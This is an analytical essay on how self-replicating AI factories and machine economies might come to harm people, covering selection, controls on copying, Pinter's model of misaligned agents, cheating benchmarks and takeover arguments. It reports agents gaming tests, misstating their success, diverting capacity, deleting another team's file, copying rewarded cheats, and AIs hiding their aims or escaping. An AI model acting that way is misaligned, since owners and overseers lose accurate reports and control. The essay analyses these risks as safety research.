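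In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, they inherit their temperament, and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people stop aggressive dogs from breeding. Selection produces selfish animals in the wild, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce, but breeders can use it to produce the traits they want.

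On this view, what matters is who controls reproduction. AI systems are so far domesticated, because developers decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that machines could be gravely dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing without supervision.

They also doubt that market competition necessarily makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, partly because of strict rules.

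The comparison with airlines works because airlines need passengers. In an economy where automated mines sell ore to automated steel mills, the customers are machines that don't need breathable air, and they may buy from whichever supplier is cheapest. Regulators could still insist on protecting people, but they would have little help from consumers.

Domestication is also a better answer to Hendrycks's claim about selfish machines than to the problem that sharing output with people slows a producer's growth. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred some dogs to attack. An owner who wants to expand will choose the factory design that expands fastest, and that factory will give people nothing even if it obeys its owner perfectly. Competition between owners could produce this result without any selection for selfish machines.

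In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. But they are less confident about breeding. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that people will have to judge complicated AI systems by how they behave, without understanding how they work inside, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures.

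Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders knew nothing about genes for thousands of years and still got the dogs they wanted. That is true, but a self-replicating factory could multiply far faster than a dog. If engineers test 1,000 copies of a factory and none fails, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would fail. Thirty doublings from a single factory would produce about a billion copies, and up to about 3 million could fail.

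Boudry also observes that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become milder. These patterns are less reassuring about machines with full closure, because such machines would not need people, whereas a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them.

Very capable machines might design their own successors. Boudry and Friederich doubt that this would be natural selection in the usual sense, because the machines would plan their development rather than leave it to chance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, still treats it as a form of evolution, in which the traits of later systems depend on how successfully earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. Harris seems right at least about how sharing affects growth, since a machine that plans to give people 10 per cent grows just as slowly as one that does so by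 accident. Foresight would help if it allowed producers to agree on limits that none of them would accept alone.

### Limits on copying and expansion

Selection can change what machines give people only if some machines give less than others and pass this difference on to their copies. Designers could try to prevent such differences by making every copy identical. A new factory could compare its software with a master copy and not start if a single bit was wrong. Living cells also correct copying errors, but digital checks can be far stricter.

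Even if some errors got through, they would take a long time to matter. Suppose that one factory in a billion stops sharing, while the rest give people 1 per cent of their output, and that it has no other advantage. At a maximum growth rate of 0.59 per year, its descendants would take about 3,500 years to make up half of all factories. If the others gave 10 per cent, this would take about 350 years. People would have plenty of time to find the factories that had stopped sharing, unless the same error also gave them another growth advantage.

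Learning is a more likely source of variation. In Chassang's simulation, farms revised their principles to remember which seeds to plant, and the promise to people became weaker in the process. Designers could keep the sharing rule in a separate part of the software that factories cannot edit, while letting them improve everything else. Designers would still have to prevent factories from learning ways around the rule, such as assigning a high value to a useless product and sending that to people.

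Making each owner's copies identical also does not remove differences between owners. One company could set all its factories to give people 10 per cent while a rival sets all of its own to give nothing. Selection between the companies would then be as strong as before.

Withholding a needed input could work against all of these producers. Suppose that self-replicating factories can make everything except advanced chips, and that chip makers supply only factories that pay the public its share. A factory that stopped paying would save money but could not make any more working copies of itself. Unlike the farms in Chassang's game, the chip makers would not give up their own chance to expand each time they refused a trade.

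Withholding chips from factories that don't pay the public's share would require the cooperation of every supplier, though the number of suppliers is fairly small. A single chip maker that sold to everybody would win every customer that didn't want to pay. The suppliers would also have to know which factories were paying. The people in Ely and Szentes's model control the electricity and still lose, because they can't tell which machines to disconnect. The restriction would also give producers a reason to develop their own chips. A factory that escapes the payment can grow 11 per cent faster when the public's share is 10 per cent, which might well justify the effort, but only about 1 per cent faster when the share is 1 per cent.

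A limit on expansion would have to do more than cap the total number of machines. The number of farms in Chassang's game never changes, yet selfish farms still take over by replacing farms that die. The cap would have to apply to each producer separately, or the authorities would have to allocate places by a rule that didn't reward saving. They could, for example, auction permits to build factories and give the proceeds to the public. A selfish company could still outbid a generous one, but the public would receive its payment.

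The same reasoning applies to any contribution that every producer must make. If all producers give people 10 per cent of their output, they all grow more slowly, but none gains on the others. Giving puts a producer at a disadvantage only when others can give less, either because giving is voluntary or because they can evade the requirement.

If one country refused to take part, the result would depend on its size and on the share that the other countries gave people. Suppose it started with a hundredth as much industry as the rest of the world and had the same maximum growth rate of 0.59. It would need about 780 years to catch up if the others gave people 1 per cent, 78 years if they gave 10 per cent, and about 16 years if they gave 50 per cent. Participating countries could therefore tolerate a small holdout for a long time if they gave people a small share, though a holdout that also ignored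 environmental rules would catch up sooner.

They could also refuse to trade with it. Chassang cites research on climate clubs, groups of countries that would use access to their markets to make others cut emissions. Such a club would work best while the outsider lacked some essential part of the supply chain. A country that could already make its own chips, robots and power stations would lose much less from being cut off.

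The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want stronger measures that put the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" central human control. A single authority with that much control could stop selection between producers, but it would also decide who was allowed to build anything, so people would depend entirely on whoever ran it.

Any system of control also needs a way to decide which machines it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can restrict copying or inheritance. One possible measure for factories is closure, the share of its own parts that a plant makes. A plant that makes 50 per cent could expand only as fast as outsiders supplied the rest, whereas one that makes 99 per cent would need close supervision.

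Inspectors could not watch every machine, so Chassang suggests training AI agents to recognise and report bad behaviour in other agents. Boudry also expects people to need obedient AI systems to hunt down feral ones, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Preventing their release is much better than having to hunt them down afterwards. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated, after centuries of effort. Factories should be easier to find than viruses because they need land and a power supply, but software that can move between factories may not be.

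### What machines need from the planet

Even if selection never made machines selfish, their physical needs might harm people. Machines and human bodies do well in different conditions. Oxygen and water corrode metal, but people need both. Chip plants use poisonous gases, and smelters run at lethal temperatures. A growing population of machines also needs mines, cooling, and large areas for collecting energy.

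Some people conclude that a self-sustaining machine economy would eventually make Earth unlivable for people, whatever its aims. Machines would keep altering their surroundings to maintain themselves, and those whose changes helped them most would last longest and leave the most copies. Over many generations, the planet would come to suit machines rather than people. Forecasts that people will die out within decades reflect a similar worry.

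The conflict is real, but "whatever its aims" is too strong. A machine that needs dry, oxygen-free air can have it inside a sealed box, which takes much less work than changing the atmosphere. The atmosphere is also so large that burning all known reserves of fossil fuel would use well under 1 per cent of its oxygen, although the effect on the climate would be disastrous.

Heat and land use are harder to contain. Ten doublings of energy use from fuel or nuclear power could warm the planet by nearly 12 degrees, and enclosing the factories would not prevent this, because the heat would still escape. A factory owner who builds on farmland gains a site, while the people who relied on the farm bear most of the loss. If sites are scarce, owners who spare farmland will lose out to those who build on it. Even machines that cared about people would therefore need limits on heat and land use that applied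 to every producer.

India's treatment of cattle shows that a dominant population can accept such limits for the sake of another species. Most Indian states ban or restrict the slaughter of cows, mainly because many Hindus regard them as sacred. A farmer might earn more by selling an old cow for meat, but the law forbids his neighbours to do this too, so he doesn't fall behind them by obeying it. India still has nearly 200 million cattle, even though they eat fodder and occupy land that people could use in other ways.

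Indians' protection of cattle shows that physical needs don't always override everything else, but it is less useful as a model for people's future. Cows give milk, and they need much the same air, water and climate as the people who protect them, so Indians don't have to keep the planet habitable specially for cattle. Machines would have to keep it habitable specially for people, or at least leave enough of it alone.

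Protecting cattle from slaughter doesn't guarantee them a good life either. In India, tractors have replaced many of the bullocks that pulled ploughs, and farmers often abandon animals they can't use or sell. The country's 2019 livestock census counted about 5 million stray cattle, many of which eat rubbish or raid crops. Water buffalo need similar land and fodder, but many of the states that protect cows allow buffalo to be slaughtered, and India is one of the world's largest exporters of buffalo meat.

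## Self-replicating machines with aims of their own

Selection can change machines over many rounds of copying, but an owner could also buy machines whose aims never quite matched hers. Suppose the software that runs the desert pump factory scores points for passing inspections as well as for selling pumps. It might use some of the factory's capacity to tune pumps to pass a pressure test that they would fail a week later. The owner can still stop the factory, but part of its capacity goes into something she doesn't want. Whether people can benefit from such machines depends on how much capacity they divert and what else they damage by doing so.

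### What prices can do about misaligned machines

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy of such firms. Each firm has a fixed amount of AI capacity. An AI agent puts an amount *a* into useful work and an amount *b* into a task the owner doesn't value, and the firm then hires workers. The agent cares about the firm's expected profit and about its score on the other task. The owner knows this but can't dictate how the agent uses the capacity. As agents divert more capacity, they raise the risk of a common loss, a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output.

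An agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to profit as to its score:

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b)

On the left, Y is output, which rises by γ per cent when useful capacity rises by 1 per cent, and m is the fraction of profits that firms expect to keep after allowing for the common loss. On the right, ψ is the weight the agent puts on its score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion becomes less attractive.

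In one of Pinter's examples, each firm has 1 unit of capacity, γ is 0.2, b₀ is 0.1, ψ is 0.023, and output is a^0.2. Without the risk of a common loss, m would be 1 and agents would divert only 1.4 per cent of capacity. If they diverted half, firms would want fewer workers, wages would fall, and the remaining useful capacity would become more profitable. One more unit of useful work would then add 0.348 to profit, compared with 0.2 when nobody diverts anything. One more unit of diversion would add only 0.038 to the score, so agents would return to useful work.

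The common loss can reverse this. In the example, it destroys 99 per cent of output and has probability 1 − e^(−5X), where X is the total capacity diverted. If agents divert half, the probability is 92 per cent and firms expect to keep only 9 per cent of their profits. This reduces what useful work adds from 0.348 to 0.032, which is less than the 0.038 that diversion adds. The disaster does not affect the scores, so agents divert even more.

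The same economy can therefore settle at very different levels of diversion. Output here is a percentage of what the economy would produce without diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of the common loss | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 92% | 83% | 16% |
| 87% | 66% | 99% | 1.5% |

The machines, owners and technology are the same in all three rows. Agents divert more when they expect others to divert more. The middle outcome is fragile because a small change in expectations would grow and move the economy away from it.

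The worst outcome occurs only if the disaster is severe. If the common loss destroyed half of output rather than 99 per cent, the only possible outcome would be diversion of about 1.9 per cent. The worst outcome also requires that the disaster not reduce scores as much as profits, since the feedback disappears if both fall by the same proportion. A machine that relied on the public power grid might therefore have its own reasons to avoid a disaster, while a network with full closure and its own power stations might have none.

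In this model, partial alignment can be enough to prevent diversion. With the other numbers unchanged, agents divert nothing if ψ, the weight on the score, is below 0.0167, even though their aims differ from their owners'. Between 0.0167 and 0.020, they divert either nothing or more than two thirds of capacity. Above 0.0272, they always divert more than 90 per cent. An owner whose machines were at 0.023 might see 3 per cent diversion and feel safe, but if ψ rose by less than a fifth, diversion of more than 90 per cent would become the only outcome.

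Machines that replaced all workers would weaken this discipline, because there would be no wages left to fall. Pinter finds that partial automation can strengthen it. When the share of tasks that need people falls from 65 to 55 per cent, diversion falls from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity, because useful AI work becomes more valuable. But if output were proportional to the number of useful machines, each machine's useful work would be worth the same however much the others diverted. Land or electricity could play the same role as labour, since rents would fall as machines did less useful work. Prices would then restrain machines least during the early expansion, when sites and power were still plentiful.

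The model also assumes that diversion produces nothing lasting. A self-replicating machine could use the diverted capacity to copy itself, so that diversion this year would increase the number of diverting machines next year. Pinter keeps the agents' aims fixed and leaves that kind of selection to other models.

### When owners build too many machines

An owner who buys another machine considers what it will earn for her but ignores two of its effects on everyone else. The machine slightly raises wages, which makes useful work less profitable for every other agent. It also diverts some of its capacity, which raises the common risk and gives the others more reason to divert. Pinter proves that a small cut in every firm's capacity would make people better off if agents divert anything and the feedback from risk isn't strong enough to make the outcome fragile. In one example, owners install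 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best.

A second industry can reverse this. Suppose one industry makes software, another makes devices, and people need both. If device makers install more AI capacity, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws the software industry's agents back to useful work.

In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in the first industry and 0.25 per cent in the second. Adding capacity to the second industry slightly reduces total diversion and makes people better off, so its owners are investing too little. Adding capacity to the first does the opposite. Pinter tried 27 combinations of the weights that agents put on their scores. Expanding the second industry helped people in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The effect on diversion disappears if customers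 can easily replace one product with the other.

A government that wanted to correct this with a charge on AI capacity would need to tell the two industries apart, because in the example a charge on the first helps people and a charge on the second harms them. A charge on both helped people in all 27 combinations, so it is the safer choice for a government that can't measure diversion.

Owners could also pay to check what their agents do. Spending more on checks doesn't always help, because when all firms do it, useful output grows, wages rise, and useful work becomes less profitable again. In the one-industry model, however, moving a little money from new machines to checks reduces diversion without reducing useful output. Owners of self-replicating factories would presumably be reluctant to do this, because each machine they gave up would also have built others.

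Putting many factories under one AI controller could help or harm. A controller that ran every firm in the first example would divert nothing, because it would take the whole common risk into account. With no common risk, it would divert about 8 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for many small agents, because it would account for the reduction in its firms' wage bill. A single controller would also be a single point of failure, which the calculation leaves out.

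Nobody has measured the quantities in this model. Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1 to 7 per cent of their capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, and that there is no second, worse outcome. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply a yearly chance of about 68 or 83 per cent. These answers are AI systems' guesses about how AI systems misbehave, so they can illustrate the model but aren't evidence of how much capacity real agents divert.

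### How often present systems cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, provides some evidence about real agents. It records how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that the highest rates were 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 50.9 per cent, for xAI's Grok 4.7. Both models were among the four used to produce Pinter's numbers.

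The rates count the runs in which agents cheated, not how much capacity they diverted. If an agent faked results in 8 runs out of 100 and spent 1 per cent of its effort in each of those runs on faking, its cheating rate would be 8 per cent, but it would divert only 0.08 per cent of its capacity. Cheating can also save effort. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using, which harmed that team but took almost no work. The tests also don't vary wages or profits, so they can't show whether agents would cheat less when useful work paid more.

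Test rates may also differ from rates in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. But inspectors miss some cheating, so the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, treats the rates found by its automated monitor as lower bounds.

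Cheating can also spread by imitation, which Pinter's model leaves out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

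Factories that shared their production records could spread bad habits in the same way, without any change in prices or in the risk of a disaster. Their owners could make this less likely by keeping rejected shortcuts out of the shared records, but the factories would then lose some information about what doesn't work.

### Kind machines and a protected Earth

Machines that divert a few per cent of their capacity could still leave people very rich. The essayist Raemon (2025), in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues that such an arrangement wouldn't last. Even if AI develops gradually, is fairly kind at first, and leaves Earth to people, Raemon guesses that most biological humans will be gone 10 to 80 years later. They might die, die out slowly, or upload themselves under pressure. Raemon considers the hopeful assumptions unrealistic and 80 years very unrealistic,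 and is very uncertain about the argument.

The argument makes several assumptions, and removing them one at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | What would change without it |
|---|---|
| Politicians can't agree to halt AI or control its growth worldwide | People could stop before machines outgrew them |
| The first very capable AIs are fairly kind to people | People would be in danger sooner |
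| Tests on weaker AIs are a fairly good guide to stronger ones | People would be in danger sooner |
| Defences stop runaway replicators, and Earth starts as a reserve | People would be in danger sooner |
| Partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system before anyone fully solves alignment | Trustworthy AIs could build lasting protection |
| No coalition has authority over all the others | A coalition could stop any group that took too much |

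Raemon's argument is then similar to the selection models. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, and a single lineage that wants to expand as fast as possible is enough to cause conflict with people. The conflict begins once the solar system has no unused matter and energy left. If energy use doubled every year, reaching that point would take less than 50 years, which is at least consistent with Raemon's dates.

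The conclusion depends on the last assumption. Three of the others are optimistic, so the predicted outcome would be worse without them. A global agreement or a full solution to alignment would help mainly by making it possible to stop the greediest replicators permanently. Raemon accepts that a coalition of AIs that cared about people could also do this, but thinks it would have to act early. If AIs think hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, a year's delay might allow many generations of change, and later AIs might no longer care about people.

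This assumption seems too strong when combined with the one about defences. A system that can find and stop every runaway replicator on Earth already has much of the power that a permanent authority would need. Its operators could require a permit for any machine to expand, and they would have decades of experience by the time resources ran short. The argument holds only if this system works well for years and then fails, or if it covers only Earth while the greedy replicators grow elsewhere. Either could happen, but Raemon gives more reason to expect replicators to expand than to expect the defenders to let them continue.

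It is also unclear how much an expanding machine population would gain from Earth. The machines would lose little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but it contains about half of the rock and metal in the four inner planets, which they might want much more. Raemon compares the temptation to take these materials to playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried to leave the native creatures alone, but the only oil fields in sight were in the middle of one of their colonies, and finding another oil field took a long time.

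One reader of the essay points out that if a region of space could be defended perfectly, the people inside it would lose the rest of the universe but would not die out. This reader doesn't see how such a defence could work. Another thinks the outcome could be bad even if the AIs didn't change, because people who controlled powerful machines could treat everybody else as colonial powers treated the people they conquered. This reader isn't persuaded by Raemon's hope that kind AIs would alter themselves to resist temptation, and notes that few billionaires give away most of their money, though they already could.

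A more hopeful reader considers machines that simply follow their owners' instructions. Competition would then favour the most vicious owners, unless the owners signed a contract not to attack one another. With such a contract, they would be so rich that keeping everyone else alive would cost them almost nothing. Another reply is that people's moral views also change, and that the end of colonial empires suggests reflection can sometimes lead people to act less greedily.

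The most direct objection is that the remedy could itself do harm. A reader who prefers to handle problems as they arise imagines someone in 1712 seeing an early steam engine and trying to plan a safe path to the present. That person could have foreseen trains but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and any drastic plan would probably have made things worse. An authority strong enough to police every replicator could also be cruel, and nobody could escape it. Raemon replies that people can rule out some bad paths without planning the whole route. This seems right, and a limit on unlicensed self-replication is one of the simpler rules they could adopt early.

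### Letting machines own property

A very different approach, supported by Goldstein and Salib among others, is to make peaceful behaviour profitable for machines by letting AI systems own property and make contracts. An AI system that people can delete or rewrite at any moment has a reason to hide its aims or escape. It would have less reason to do so if it could earn money and spend it on what it wanted.

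Suppose a machine about as capable as a person cares only about making paperclips. If it steals steel, somebody may switch it off, and it will make no more paperclips. If it can work for wages and buy steel, it can keep making them for years while its employers benefit from its work. People would also lose little by letting machines earn wages if alignment turned out to be easy, because aligned machines could give their earnings to people.

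Critics answer that every legal code forbids something that would serve a misaligned machine's aims. The paperclip maker can make more paperclips with a factory than without one, but it might make even more if it secretly released a disease that killed the people competing with it for steel. Most people never consider murdering a competitor, because they care about behaving properly in the eyes of others. They also punish those who don't, even at some loss to themselves. A society of machines that obeyed the law only when doing so served their aims would need police, judges and soldiers whom nobody could bribe. Supporters reply that human norms spread because cheating usually failed, and that machines in a similar position would learn similar habits.

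The case for trade is strongest while people have something to offer. Suppose a woman's work is worth $0.70 an hour, or $1,400 for a 2,000-hour year, but her land would be worth $10,000 a year to a machine. The machine gains at most part of the $1,400 by hiring her. If it rents her land, it pays her most of the $10,000, and if it takes the land, it keeps the full amount. When people have little to sell except their property, the gains from trade no longer protect them, and their safety depends on whether anyone would stop the theft.

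Property could still help, because it gives machines something to lose. If a machine with wealth W can seize property worth G, and loses all its wealth if somebody stops it, the attempt pays on average when

p < G/(G + W)

where p is the chance that somebody stops it. A machine worth 1 unit that could take 10 would try unless the chance was at least 91 per cent. For a machine worth 1,000 units, a chance of 1 per cent would be enough to deter it. The same reasoning gives some protection to a small human share. If machines owned 99.9 per cent of everything, seizing the rest would not be worth even a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it all.

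That protection disappears if all the machines act together and nobody else can stop them, since p is then zero. They might offer people a bargain to avoid a fight, but the terms would get worse as people became easier to defeat. A self-replicating machine could also let one copy commit the theft and pass the gains to the others, so the law would have to hold every copy responsible.

Machines that own property could also become richer than people without breaking any law. If machines began with 1 per cent of all capital and reinvested all their income, while people consumed half of theirs, the machines would own half of all capital in about 16 years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year. Supporters think people could still retire comfortably because machines would create so much wealth. That is possible if people keep shares and land, but someone with neither property nor valuable work to offer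 would gain nothing from the right to make contracts.

While machines still depend on people for chips, repairs and working courts, people could let them own property only if they make lasting payments to everyone and accept liability for every copy of themselves. People could also record human and machine property in the same register, so that a machine that attacked people's property titles would put its own at risk.
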